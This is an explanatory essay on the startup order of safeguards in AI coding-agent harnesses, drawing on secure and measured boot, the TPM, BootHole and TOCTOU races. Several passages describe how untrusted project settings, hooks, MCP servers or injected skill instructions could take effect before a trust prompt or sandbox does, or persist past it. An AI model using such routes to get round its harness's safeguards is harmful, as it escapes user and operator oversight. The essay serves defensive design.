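# The order in which AI agents activate safeguards at startup, on resume and when loading extensions

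## What happens before an AI agent receives its first instruction?

An AI agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that lets it read and edit files, run commands and call other services. That software, called the *agent harness*, builds the model's context (the text the model receives with each request), runs the tools the model chooses, stores sessions and enforces permissions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding harnesses, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Harnesses range from roughly 100 lines of Python around a single shell tool in Mini-SWE-agent, a research baseline, to about 1.1 million lines of Rust in OpenAI's Codex. Most of the extra code in the large products handles safety, extensions, user interfaces and other functions that have little to do with finishing the task, and much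 of it has to start up.

A harness also carries *safeguards*, which are controls that limit or record what the agent or its helper programs do. Permission rules and logs are safeguards, as are sandboxes, which restrict the files and network addresses a process can reach. Each safeguard becomes active at a particular moment, while the harness is also loading other things. Some of these are *untrusted input*, meaning code, settings, text or saved state that someone other than the user or operator may have written. Even a well-built safeguard fails if untrusted input takes effect before it does.

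When a developer downloads a project from the internet, opens a terminal in the project's folder and starts a coding agent, a lot happens before the developer types anything.

### From launch to first prompt

Products differ in the middle of the startup sequence, but a typical launch begins with an ordinary process that runs with the developer's privileges and can therefore read whatever the developer can. The process first looks for its settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks several places, listed here from highest to lowest precedence: the organisation's managed settings, command-line values, the developer's private settings for the project, the project's shared settings file, and the developer's general settings. The shared file is part of the project folder, so when a developer downloads a stranger's project, the stranger's settings take precedence over the developer's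 general ones.

Those settings help determine the *permission mode*, which decides which agent actions need approval. By default, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal start in a mode where a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic prevents projects from setting some values. For example, since version 2.1.257, a project file can no longer select the mode that bypasses permission checks. Other harnesses combine their layers of settings differently. Codex treats the organisation's settings as defaults that users and projects can override, but a separate set of requirements restricts what those layers may contain. Mistral Vibe merges six layers and includes the project's layer only if the developer trusts the project.

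Settings can also define environment variables, name-and-value pairs that the harness passes to the programs it starts. A variable can decide which copy of a program runs or which server receives a request. The harness then runs Git, the version-control program, to give the model the project's current branch and recent changes. Git reads its own configuration from the folder, and that configuration can name more programs for Git to run. The harness also has to authenticate to the company that serves the model, using either a stored key or a credential helper, which is a program named in its settings. From then on, the harness holds a credential that an attacker could steal.

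Around this point the developer sees the first question, the *trust prompt*, which asks whether the user trusts the folder's contents. The time between launch and the answer is the *pre-trust window*. Anthropic's security documentation describes such a prompt for interactive sessions in any folder the user has not yet trusted. Claude Code immediately applies project rules that forbid an action or require approval for it, but waits for the answer before applying rules that allow an action and most environment variables. This order is sensible because permissions written by a stranger can do much more harm than extra prohibitions, which are mostly a nuisance.

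In Gemini CLI, a harness that Google closed to its consumer tiers in June 2026, the trust prompt is optional and off by default, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*. When the feature is on, the program scans the folder before the user decides whether to trust it. It lists the commands, helper programs and setting overrides it found, and warns about settings that would approve tools automatically or disable the sandbox. If the user declines, Gemini CLI ignores the project's settings and environment files. In *headless mode*, where no person is present to answer prompts, it exits with an error unless the operator has told it to skip the check.

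Helper programs start next. An *MCP server* is a program or remote service that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. A local server runs as a process on the developer's machine, and the project's own files may define it. Eight of the eleven harnesses in the source-code study support the protocol; Pi, a deliberately minimal harness, omits support on principle. Harnesses also differ in whether they ask the developer to approve these servers separately from the workspace. Anthropic documents a separate approval prompt for servers that a project defines. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that such servers can start with no further prompt once the developer trusts the workspace, and Sergey (2026), in *TrustFall*, reported the same behaviour in four command-line agents, including Claude Code.

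A *hook* is a command that the harness runs when a named event occurs, without the model choosing it. Claude Code has a hook event for the start of a session, which developers use to load recent issues or set up an environment. This event fires before MCP servers are available to hooks. According to Anthropic, a session-start hook that calls an MCP tool therefore does not run at launch, and the only trace is a line in the debug log. A startup check written this way would not run at launch, even if its logic were correct.

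By now the harness has gathered most of what the model will read. In the worked example in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, about 7,850 tokens (words or pieces of words) load silently before a user prompt of 45. They include:

- Anthropic's own instructions to the model
- notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions
- the names of MCP tools
- one-line descriptions of *skills*, which are folders of instructions and optional scripts that the model can call on
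- instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, where a project records its conventions

The project's instruction file alone takes up 1,800 tokens, forty times the length of the request. Anthropic's current description of this loading process adds that AGENTS.md, a file format many harnesses share, can replace CLAUDE.md.

Agents differ in whether they require trust before loading instruction files. Gemini CLI doesn't load a folder's instruction files until the user trusts the folder. Pi requires trust before loading a project's extensions, but loads its instruction files regardless. Hermes, from Nous Research, scans each instruction file for known patterns of prompt injection (text written to override the model's instructions) and blocks the whole file if it finds one.

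Finally, the developer types the first message. Claude Code allows typing while session-start hooks are still running, but the model does not give its first reply until they finish. A session-start hook can also supply the first message in place of the developer.

### Three ways an input takes effect

Everything in that sequence either runs as code, changes a setting, or enters the model's context. The last moment at which a safeguard can still help depends on which of these it does.

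Code is the most urgent case because when the harness starts a hook or a local MCP server, the program runs immediately with the user's privileges. The model is not involved, so rules about which tools it may call do not restrict the program. A sandbox can, but only if it is in place when the process starts. For example, Bubblewrap, which Codex uses on Linux, launches a program inside a restricted environment but cannot confine one that is already running outside it.

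A setting takes effect only by changing what later steps do, including which safeguards start and how strict they are. The harness therefore has to check where a value came from before merging it with the rest.

Text in the context acts only through the model, so it has no effect until the harness sends the first request. Anything the model then attempts is still subject to the permission rules and the sandbox, if those are in force. Instruction files are limited as safeguards because they, too, act only through the model. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) separates instructions, permission enforcement, sandboxing and operating-system isolation, and treats instructions as advisory. For example, a line in CLAUDE.md that forbids touching the production database is a request that the model will probably follow.

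A single input, such as a session-start hook, can take all three routes. The hook begins as an entry in a settings file, runs as a command, and prints text that goes into the model's context. It can also write to a special file whose contents Claude Code runs as shell code before each later Bash command in the session. So whatever a hook writes there before a safeguard starts continues to run after the safeguard has started.

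### The ordering requirement

The *ordering requirement* is that every safeguard that governs an input must be active before that input can have any effect. If A(s) is the time when safeguard s becomes active, and E(i) is the earliest time when input i can have an effect, then A(s) < E(i) must hold for every safeguard s that governs i.

A safeguard has to be active before whatever it governs, but the other startup steps can happen in any order. For example, a sandbox that governs only MCP servers may start after the harness has loaded instruction files. A safeguard is active only once it is being enforced, so a sandbox that the settings request but the harness has not yet started does not count.

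The harness reads settings to determine which safeguards to start, so some input has to come before any safeguard. It can avoid this circularity by taking that first input from somewhere the project's author cannot write, such as the organisation's managed settings or the user's own. The harness may still read the project's files early, as Gemini CLI does in its scan, as long as it only shows the result to the user.

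The six events below show how the requirement applies. The downloaded project defines an MCP server, the safeguard is the trust prompt, and the developer will refuse to trust the project.

| Event | Correct order | One pair swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness process starts | The harness process starts |
| 2 | The harness applies organisation and user settings | The harness applies organisation and user settings |
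| 3 | The harness reads the project's file and finds the MCP server | The harness reads the project's file and finds the MCP server |
| 4 | The developer answers "no" to the trust prompt | The harness reaches the step that starts the server, and the server runs |
| 5 | The harness reaches the step that starts the server, and skips it | The developer answers "no" to the trust prompt |
| 6 | The harness accepts the first prompt | The harness accepts the first prompt |

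The prompt in the right-hand column works correctly. It shows the proper question, waits for the answer, records the refusal and blocks every project component that comes later. A test of the prompt on its own would pass in both columns. But in the right-hand column, a stranger's program is already running with the developer's privileges while the developer reads the question, and stopping it afterward does not bring back a file it has already copied elsewhere. A log that starts one event late is an even harder failure to notice, because every entry is true but the event most worth recording is missing.

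Careful ordering can also prevent later attacks. Hermes has a switch that turns off most approval prompts, and it reads that switch only once, when its approval code loads. Barbaste and colleagues explain that this is meant to stop a skill carrying injected instructions from flipping the switch while the agent runs.

### Resuming a session or adding an extension is also a start

The ordering requirement applies whenever new untrusted input can take effect. Launching the program is only the most obvious such moment, so the requirement still matters after the first prompt arrives.

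When the developer closes the agent, its process ends, along with any safeguards running inside it. Resuming starts a new process, which has to rebuild those safeguards and also loads the saved conversation, an input the first start didn't have. Claude Code runs its session-start hooks again on resume. For most other hooks, it restores the text they added to earlier turns without rerunning them, so details such as commit identifiers can be out of date. The folder may also have changed between sessions. A project update can bring new settings and new MCP servers, while Claude Code normally keeps the answer to the folder's trust prompt that the developer gave before the update.

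An *extension* is a plugin, skill, hook package or MCP server that someone adds to a harness, possibly hours into a session. Soldani notes that enabling a Claude Code plugin can put executables on the shell's search path, start background processes and replace the system prompt, the model's core instructions. A single click can therefore give a running agent new code, changed settings and new context. Adding one extension may also install others. For example, Codex can install the MCP servers that a skill lists as dependencies, with or without asking first.

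Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits to the running session, including edits to permissions and hooks. A skill in the project folder can also contain hooks, which Claude Code registers when the user or the model first invokes the skill. In a headless run, it registers them even if nobody has ever trusted the folder.

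## How does a computer check software before running it?

A computer at power-on has the same circular problem as a harness at launch, because some code has to run before anything can check code. Hardware makers have worked on this problem since at least the early 2000s. Their solution depends on strict ordering, and much of it would make sense in a harness too.

### The chain of trust

A personal computer starts in stages. The processor first runs *firmware*, the software stored on the motherboard, which sets up the hardware. The firmware starts a *boot loader*, a small program that finds the operating system and loads its core, the *kernel*. The kernel then starts everything else, which may eventually include a coding agent. Each stage has full control of the machine while it runs, so a malicious boot loader can alter the kernel, including any security checks it contains, before starting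 it.

The usual defence is for each stage to measure the next one before handing over control. A *measurement* is a cryptographic hash of the component, a short number (32 bytes with the common SHA-256 function) that changes if even one bit of the component changes. The firmware measures the boot loader before running it, and the boot loader does the same for the kernel. This sequence is called the *chain of trust*. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023), an industry standard for PC firmware, requires the earliest firmware code to measure any component before transferring control to it. If a malicious boot loader ran before it was measured, it could replace itself with a clean copy, and the measurement would then produce the clean copy's hash.

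Nothing runs before the code that forms the first link, so nothing can measure it. In *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024) call this code the root of trust for measurement, and point out that if an attacker can subvert the first measurement, none of the later ones can be trusted. Manufacturers have to protect the code some other way, for example by putting it in memory that nobody can rewrite or by accepting only signed updates. A harness protects its starting point in the same way when it takes its first settings from a place the project's author cannot write to.

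### Refusing code and recording it

Two mechanisms with easily confused names use this chain. *Secure boot* blocks unapproved code. Before starting a program, the firmware checks its digital signature against a database of accepted signers and a list of forbidden programs and signers.

In *measured boot*, each stage records a measurement, or hash, of the next stage and then runs it regardless of the result. Malware therefore starts normally, but its hash stays in the record, where someone can find it later.

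Secure boot acts immediately and without outside help. But a signature only establishes who approved a program, and every version the signer ever approved will pass until someone revokes it. Measured boot identifies the exact version and can cover settings as well as programs, but it achieves nothing unless someone examines the record or makes something depend on it. Many machines use both. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* describes reference firmware that measures secure boot's configuration, including whether it is on, which keys it accepts and which programs it forbids. The firmware also records when someone switches on a firmware debugger or switches off the protection against devices that read memory directly. Someone reading the record can therefore tell whether secure boot was on, as well as which programs ran.

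### A register that software cannot rewind

The record must be stored where the measured software cannot alter it. On a PC, this is the *Trusted Platform Module*, or TPM, usually a separate chip on the motherboard. It holds cryptographic keys and a set of *platform configuration registers*, typically 24, each large enough for one hash. Other code computes the hashes and sends them to the TPM, which does not inspect software itself. By convention, firmware uses registers 0 to 7 and the operating system uses 8 to 15. Most of the firmware's registers come in pairs, with an even-numbered one for code and an odd-numbered one for its settings.

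Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only *extend* them, and the TPM computes the result:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the TPM joins the old value and the new measurement end to end before hashing them. The register always holds a single number that depends on every measurement it has received.

As a simplified example, suppose a register starts at 0 and the hash function multiplies the register's old value by 7, adds each component's measurement and keeps the last three digits. The computer starts a boot loader with measurement 12, then an access-control module with measurement 45, then a network driver with measurement 83.

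| Step | Expected start | Altered module | Driver before module |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component | Loader: 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | Loader: 12 | Loader: 12 |
| Second component | Module: 7 × 12 + 45 = 129 | Altered module: 7 × 12 + 46 = 130 | Driver: 7 × 12 + 83 = 167 |
| Third component | Driver: 7 × 129 + 83 = 986 | Driver: 7 × 130 + 83 = 993 | Module: 7 × 167 + 45 = 1,214, so 214 |

Every component in the last column is genuine, and all three would pass a check against a list of approved hashes. The final value is different only because the network driver ran before the module that was supposed to restrict it. The register records the order of measurements, so it reflects the order in which components ran only if each stage measures the next one before running it.

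Unlike a real hash function, the toy function is easy to work backwards. In the middle column, the altered module could hide itself by reporting 76 instead of 83 for the driver, since 7 × 130 + 76 is 986, the expected value. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256, so an attacker would need on the order of 2²⁵⁶ guesses.

This is also why a component that has already run cannot erase its own record. The previous stage put the component's hash into the register before the component's first instruction executed, and the component can only extend the register further. It cannot reset the register without resetting the whole machine, which would send the processor back to the root of trust, where measurement begins again. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, state the general requirement that a boot loader must not be able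 to alter what the earlier stage recorded about it.

Once a malicious component has control, it can still skip measuring the components that come after it or send false measurements. The record is therefore reliable only up to and including the first malicious component. If the fourth hash is unknown, for example, the fifth is weak evidence of what ran next.

The standard also covers what happens if the TPM fails to start. If the firmware carried on, later code might start the TPM successfully and give it a perfect set of false measurements. The Trusted Computing Group therefore has the firmware cut off access to the TPM until the next power cycle or, if it can't do that, disable or reboot the machine. If the TPM works but the firmware fails to take one of its core measurements, the firmware extends an error value into registers 0 to 7. The computer may still boot, but those registers no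 longer match the expected values, so it can't prove that it is healthy. Both responses *fail closed*, meaning they stop or restrict operation when a safeguard cannot be started or checked.

Measured boot can also control access to secrets on the machine itself, through a technique called *sealing*. The TPM encrypts a secret, such as a disk-encryption key, and releases it only if chosen registers hold chosen values. Malware in the boot sequence changes those values, so the disk stays locked. Sealing can also limit when a secret is available. Just before the firmware hands over to the operating system, it extends a marker into its registers, which changes their values. If a secret is sealed to the earlier value, the firmware can use it before adding the marker, but even a legitimate operating system can't obtain it afterward.

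### Convincing another machine

So far the record is inside the machine under suspicion. *Remote attestation* is the procedure for sending another party signed evidence of which components were measured. It has to cope with what Fedorkow and colleagues call the "Lying Endpoint" problem, in which malicious software also controls what the machine reports about itself. Their procedure for network equipment goes roughly as follows:

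1. The *verifier*, a separate machine, generates a *nonce*, a random number it has never used before, and sends it with a request for certain registers.
2. The TPM packages the register values with the nonce and signs them with a key that never leaves the chip. The signed package is a *quote*.
3. The device returns the quote along with its *event log*, a list of every measurement in order with a note of what each one covered.
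4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. A wrong nonce suggests that the device is replaying a quote from some earlier time, when it was healthy.
5. The verifier applies the extend rule to each log entry in turn and compares the result with the signed register values. The log itself has no signature, but any edit to it will produce a mismatch here.
6. The verifier compares the entries with *reference values*, which are known good hashes, normally published and signed by the software's supplier.

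If any check fails, the verifier should not trust the device. The verifier also has to confirm that the signing key belongs to the device it is checking, because a compromised router could otherwise forward a healthy router's quote as its own.

The last step is easy for early boot but hard for everything later. The firmware, boot loader and kernel each start once, in a fixed order, so the supplier can publish a single expected value for a register. Once the operating system is running, programs start in an order that varies between boots, so there may be no single correct final value, and the verifier has to check each log entry individually.

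A nonce shows that the TPM signed the values after the verifier asked for them, but the values may be hours old. Birkholz and colleagues add that a device's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence. The register can also stay the same when a component changes in memory after being measured.

### Measuring files, and starting a new chain

Boot measurements traditionally ended around the kernel, so they left out nearly all the software people use. In *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*, Sailer, Zhang and colleagues (2004) extended the chain of measurements on Linux from the firmware up to applications. Their system, now part of the Linux kernel and usually called IMA, hashes each executable file before loading it, adds the hash to a list in the kernel and extends a TPM register. They tried it on a web server, where it detected rootkits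 (malware that hides itself in the operating system) with a slowdown they considered practical.

Current IMA typically uses register 10. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, the first entry in its list is a hash of registers 0 to 9, which ties later entries to the boot that preceded them. IMA can also *appraise* a file, which means comparing it with a good value stored alongside it and refusing access if they don't match. The administrator's policy determines which files IMA records and which it appraises.

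Under *Measurement Bypass-Protection*, the 2004 paper describes what happens in the original design when the system cannot measure something correctly or finds that something may be evading measurement. The kernel extends the register with a random value, leaves that value out of the log and deletes it. The computer keeps working, but its log no longer matches its register, so it fails every attestation until it reboots. Under *Validating Measurements*, the paper addresses the possibility that the measuring code was never there. That code is itself measured when it runs, so a verifier can look for it in the log.

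IMA works mainly on files, so it may not record code that arrives in some other way, such as text piped straight into an interpreter. Coding agents often run code this way.

Anyone relying on a long chain has to trust, or at least recognise, everything in it. *Late launch* avoids some of this by beginning a fresh chain on a machine that is already running. When software requests a late launch, the processor resets a separate group of registers, measures a small block of code into them and runs that block in isolation from the operating system. Ordinary software cannot fake the reset, because it has to come over a hardware channel that only the processor can use. The Trusted Computing Group treats the new chain and the boot chain as independent, with only the TPM in common. Late launch therefore reduces the *trusted computing base*, the components that must work correctly for a security guarantee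 to hold, so a flaw in the boot loader need not undermine a claim about the isolated block.

### BootHole: a signed program and an unsigned file

In April 2020, researchers from the firmware security company Eclypsium told the maintainers of GRUB2, the boot loader in most Linux distributions, that they had found a way around secure boot. The flaw became known as BootHole (CVE-2020-10713). The maintainers' account, in Linux Today's *An inside look at CVE-2020-10713, a.k.a. the GRUB2 "BootHole"*, gives it a severity score of 8.2 out of 10.

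GRUB2 reads a text file, grub.cfg, that contains the commands for starting the operating system. CERT Coordination Center's *GRUB2 bootloader is vulnerable to buffer overflow* (2020) describes BootHole, a memory error in the code that parsed this file. An attacker could exploit the error with a crafted file and run any code. Changing the file required administrator privileges, so BootHole was useful to attackers who already had access to a machine and wanted to stay there, underneath the operating system, with secure boot still switched on.

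On many Linux machines, the firmware checks the signature of a small program called a *shim*, which then checks GRUB2. These checks all worked, and both programs were genuine and unmodified. But the configuration file grub.cfg, which determined what GRUB2 did next, had no signature, and nothing in the chain checked it.

A check on programs must therefore also cover the settings those programs read, and it must happen before the programs parse them. Measured boot was ahead of secure boot in covering settings. Jones (2018), in *Add GRUB's PCR Usage to README.tpm*, noted two years before BootHole that Fedora's version of GRUB2 already measured every command it ran from grub.cfg. Current GRUB2 measures each command into register 8 and each file it reads into register 9. The file measurement is the better protection against a bug like BootHole. TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains* shows that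 GRUB2 measures a file as it opens it, so the hash of a malicious grub.cfg should already be in the register when parsing begins. GRUB2 records commands later, and an exploit in the parser might take over before it does. In either case the malicious code still runs, and the measurement matters only if a verifier receives it or a sealed secret depends on it.

GRUB2's measuring also has an ordering problem. The feature is an optional module, and the GNU GRUB manual warns that GRUB2 measures nothing until that module loads. The manual recommends building the module into GRUB2's core to avoid this gap. A harness that loads its logging as a plugin would have the same gap, because it would log nothing until the plugin loaded.

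Red Hat engineers working on confidential computing proposed a way to avoid measuring settings separately. Their version of GRUB2 would have its initial configuration embedded in the program file and support only a very limited set of commands. Measuring the program would then also cover the configuration, and there would be fewer register values to predict.

Fixing the parser was easier than blocking the old copies of GRUB2, which still had valid signatures. An attacker could install one on a fully updated machine, as Microsoft warned in a message passed on by AusCERT, an Australian security response team. The old versions therefore had to be added to the forbidden list in each machine's firmware. But a computer that receives the new list before it receives a new boot loader cannot start its operating system, and the new list also stops old installation discs and recovery media from working.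 The safe order is to replace the boot loader before updating the list, although the machine stays exposed between the two steps.

Vendors had to update their boot loaders, shims and installers, and Microsoft's signing authority had to sign the new shims. Administrators had to update their systems and disaster-recovery media before the revocation could take effect. The CERT Coordination Center recommended testing the patches first, since some had reportedly left machines unable to boot. GRUB2 now also supports revocation by generation number. Each release carries a number that developers raise after a serious security fix, and the machine stores the lowest number it will accept. Raising that minimum revokes all the older releases at once, without listing each one.

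### What carries over to an agent harness

"Measure, then run" applies to a harness's code almost unchanged. Before starting a hook or a local MCP server, the harness can hash the program and compare the result with what the user or the organisation approved. Given BootHole, it should also measure the settings entry that names the program, including its arguments and environment variables, and whatever the program goes on to load. Many MCP servers start from a one-line command that downloads the latest version of a package, and the hash of that line stays the same even when the package changes. Old versions are a problem here too, because an extension with a known flaw keeps its valid signature until someone revokes it.

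According to coreboot's *Measured Boot* documentation, the open-source firmware puts data that "never stays the same" in a separate register so that it doesn't affect the predictable ones. A harness could likewise keep one record for its program files and managed settings, another for extensions and a third for the project's files, so that editing a README wouldn't change the first two.

The hardware protection is much harder to reproduce. Hooks have the same privileges as the harness, so a hook that runs before any sandbox can probably edit a log the harness keeps in the user's home folder, or any register it simulates in software. The record needs to be somewhere the hook cannot write, such as a process under another account or a separate machine. It is unclear whether that would let an agent prove to an outsider that its safeguards were active. A more modest option, modeled on late launch,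 is that a harness could start a clean, isolated process for each new extension rather than try to show that a session that has been running for hours can be trusted.

Exact sequences don't carry over well either. A harness may start several MCP servers at once, and they can finish in a different order each time, which would give a different final value at every launch. The ordering requirement doesn't call for a fixed sequence, though, so a verifier can check the log for only the pairs of events whose order matters. The procedure suits sessions that people close and resume even less well. Fedorkow and colleagues leave out sleep and hibernation because network equipment typically does not sleep.

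The most serious difference is in the inputs. Step six of attestation relies on someone having published the expected hash in advance. A supplier can do that for a kernel, but nobody can do it for a bug report that a stranger filed this morning. TianoCore tells firmware developers to keep changeable data, such as clock readings and fan speeds, out of the registers. Applied to an agent, that rule would exclude a large part of what the model reads.

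Even where a reference value exists, a hash is of limited use for checking natural language. It can confirm that an instruction file is the same one a colleague reviewed last week, but correcting a typo and deleting a "not" both produce a new hash, with nothing to show which change was made. GRUB2 handing control to a text file was a bug that a patch could remove, whereas a language model follows text by design. Measuring that text can show which version arrived and when, but it can't limit what the model does with it.

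## Why can a check succeed and the protection still fail?

A measurement records what a component was when it was hashed, and other checks are also limited to the moment they ran. If the component can change afterward, the program that relied on the check may use something that nobody checked. Security engineers call this flaw *TOCTOU*, for time-of-check to time-of-use. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) traces it to two studies of operating-system security from the 1970s. Engineers learned most of what they know about it from files on Unix.

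### A name that changes its meaning

Some Unix programs run with the privileges of root, the administrator account, even when an ordinary user starts them. Suppose such a program saves a log to a file that the user names. Root can write to any file, so the program must check whether the user may write to this one. Since 1979, Unix has had a function, access(), that checks the user's permissions rather than root's. If the check succeeds, the program calls open() and starts writing.

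Both functions take a path, such as /tmp/X. A path is a set of directions that the kernel follows afresh each time, so the same path can lead to two different files:

1. The attacker puts a harmless file at /tmp/X and asks the program to write to it.
2. The program calls access(), and the kernel correctly reports that the attacker may write to the file.
3. The attacker makes /tmp/X a name for the system's password file instead.
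4. The program calls open() as root and writes to the password file.

Several versions of xterm, a common terminal program, had this flaw. The access() call returned a correct result, but for a file that the program never opened.

Bishop and Dilger describe two conditions that must both hold for an attacker to exploit the gap between a check and the step that relies on it. The program must contain such a gap (the programming condition), and the attacker must be able to change something during it (the environmental condition). The environmental condition depends on every directory along the path, since anyone who controls one of them can redirect everything below it. If no untrusted user can write anywhere on the path, the gap is harmless.

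A newly downloaded project folder meets the environmental condition as soon as the developer pulls an update or one of the project's own programs starts running. Before then, it may seem not to meet the condition, because its author can no longer edit it.

These flaws are hard to find by reading code. Bishop and Dilger's scanner reported 24 suspicious pairs of calls in the mail program sendmail, but only five met the programming condition. Bishop and Dilger also showed that no tool can decide correctly for every program whether it has an exploitable flaw of this kind.

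### Why repeating the check failed

*Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004) proves that checking permissions again after opening a file cannot work reliably under three assumptions: permission checks work only on paths, no single call both checks a file and opens it, and the attacker can win any race. The attacker puts the permitted file at the path just before each check and replaces it with the protected file just after. Every check then runs on the permitted file and every other call runs on the same protected file, so the program finds no inconsistency.

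Dean and Hu then weakened the third assumption. Suppose the attacker wins each race with probability p. The program calls access() and open(), repeats the pair k more times, and confirms that it opened the same file every time. That makes 2k + 2 calls with 2k + 1 gaps between them, and the attacker has to swap the files in every gap, so

chance of a successful attack ≈ p^(2k+1)

With k = 7 and p = 0.1, this is 0.1¹⁵, or one in a quadrillion. Their measurements suggested that p was usually much smaller. Their attack on the unrepeated check succeeded 14 times in a million on a single-processor FreeBSD machine and 117,573 times in a million on a two-processor machine.

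About a year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues broke the defence in a reply that reuses Dean and Hu's title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. At k = 7, their attack worked in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. The formula was correct, but the attacker could raise p. The attacker chose the path, and could route it through a huge number of directories that the computer had to fetch from disk, which stalled the program in the middle of each call. The file system also recorded when the program followed a link, so the attacker knew when to make the next swap. Together, these techniques brought p close to 1, which made p¹⁵ close to 1 too. Even at k = 100, the attack worked in 22 of 100 trials on Linux and in all 100 on FreeBSD.

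A short gap is therefore weak protection if the attacker can lengthen it or see when it opens. Agent harnesses often have long gaps to begin with. A developer may spend a minute reading a trust prompt, and in that time another process may be able to edit the files the prompt describes.

### Tying the use to the check

A harness needs a guarantee that the bytes used are the bytes that were checked. There are several ways to get it, but each leaves something uncovered.

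The cleanest fix is to make the check and the use a single *atomic* operation, which nothing else can interrupt. Borisov and colleagues recommend that the privileged program start a helper process, which gives up root's privileges and opens the file as the ordinary user. The kernel then checks permission as part of opening the file, and the helper passes the open file back. On Linux this took 135 microseconds, against 30 for Dean and Hu's defence at k = 7, which is a small delay for a defence that works. Kernels provide an atomic operation for file permissions, but a harness has to build its own for checks such as whether the user approved an MCP server.

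A program can also keep using the object it checked instead of looking it up again by name. A Unix program that opens a file receives a *file descriptor*, a number that refers directly to that file whatever happens to the path. On systems that could change a file's permissions through its descriptor, sendmail's author fixed one of the flaws that Bishop and Dilger found. But a descriptor determines only which file the program is using, so anyone with write access can still edit the contents.

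Copying the file first also protects against edits. The harness copies the input to a place where only it can write, checks the copy, and never reads the original again. An old flaw in the Unix passwd program shows the danger of rereading the original. On some systems, the program read a password file, closed it, and later read it again under the same name, and an attacker could redirect the name between the two readings. Copying is slow for a large project, and the copy has to include everything that will run, even packages that a settings entry would otherwise download at launch.

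Finally, the harness can store a hash of what the user approved, recompute it before each use, and ask again if the two differ. Unlike a file descriptor, a stored hash survives a restart, so this method suits approvals that have to last for weeks. An easy mistake is to hash a file by name and then open it again by name to run it, which recreates the gap between access() and open(). The harness should instead read the file once, then hash and run what it read. One drawback of this method is that the harness also asks again after harmless edits.

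Even an exact byte match doesn't check whether the permission is still valid. In one experiment in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), the approval for changing a support ticket changes while the ticket, the operation and the content stay the same, so comparing hashes would not reveal the problem. The paper also describes how LangChain, a framework for building agents, shows a person the current state when the model requests a write, accepts the approval later, and then performs the write without rechecking. The proposed protection checks for a current approval of that exact write before the tool runs and again at the service that makes the change. Of 131 attempted writes, it allowed the 62 that had such an approval and refused the other 69.

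### Memory that changes after measurement

The same problem affects measured boot. *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* (Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2008) points out that the TPM's registers record software as it was when it loaded, but other parties use them to judge the software running now.

To demonstrate this, they wrote a small login program, let the computer measure and load it, and then changed one instruction in memory so that the program accepted wrong passwords. The TPM kept reporting the original measurement. Removing their tool restored the instruction, so inspecting memory afterwards would not have revealed the change. An attacker who can do this can also defeat sealing, since the registers still hold the expected values.

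The demonstration assumed an attacker with enough control over the kernel to change how it maps memory. The result still counts against attestation, which is supposed to reveal that kind of compromise, even though such an attacker could do a great deal of damage anyway.

Bratus and colleagues propose that the processor's memory hardware should interrupt any attempt to change measured memory and notify the TPM. The hardware would also have to watch for changes to address mappings, because an attacker can leave the measured memory untouched and make its address point somewhere else. Their prototype replaces the new hardware with Xen, software that runs beneath an operating system and can intercept its memory updates.

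In a harness, this approach would suit program code and finished security policies, which don't need to change during a session, but not the conversation, which changes with every message.

### When a model has to think between the check and the use

In the Unix examples, the gap between two calls was usually a tiny fraction of a second. An agent often reads something, waits while a language model generates the next action, and then carries it out, so the gap can last many seconds.

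*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of this problem in agents that use tools. Lilienthal and Hong started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test suite with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office accounts, and kept the 66 that were suitable and needed at least two tool calls. They labelled these by hand and classed 56 as vulnerable, meaning that one call read something and a later call assumed it had not changed.

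They tried three defences:

- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage plans that check first and act later reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring tool calls** for risky pairs caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's own call sequences, and 14% in the sequences that the agent planned itself. OpenAI's GPT-4o had picked out the risky pairs in advance from the tools' descriptions, without seeing the user's request.
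- **Fusing two risky calls into one tool** cut the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the Slack tasks.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Across 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to about five, too small to support much of a conclusion. It is also odd that only 12% of runs were vulnerable when more than 80% of the plans were labeled vulnerable by hand. Lilienthal and Hong do not explain the difference. The 12% may include only cases the monitor caught, since 14% of 55 plans is also about eight.

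The shorter gap may be less useful than it looks. In one of the paper's logged examples, the model lists the Slack channels, reads the messages and writes its reply before the fused tool takes over. The tool then lists the channels again and immediately sends the reply. The paper doesn't describe the tool comparing the new list with the old one. Without that comparison, the reply still depends on what the model read earlier.

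The labels are uncertain too. They mark a broad category, tasks where a change could matter, and nobody attacked the agents to measure how often harm would follow. Lilienthal and Hong report no second labeller, so it is hard to know whether other people would have agreed on the 56. The experiments also mainly used GPT-4o, which is now well out of date. A newer model might reread a resource before changing it, or might think for longer and widen the gap between the check and the change.

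*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a web page changes while an agent is deciding what to do. The study ran ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. In one case, the user asks for a plane ticket if it costs no more than $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 during that time. All ten agents failed whenever a value changed or a time limit expired. Seven also failed when the layout shifted, for example when an advertisement appeared over the intended button.

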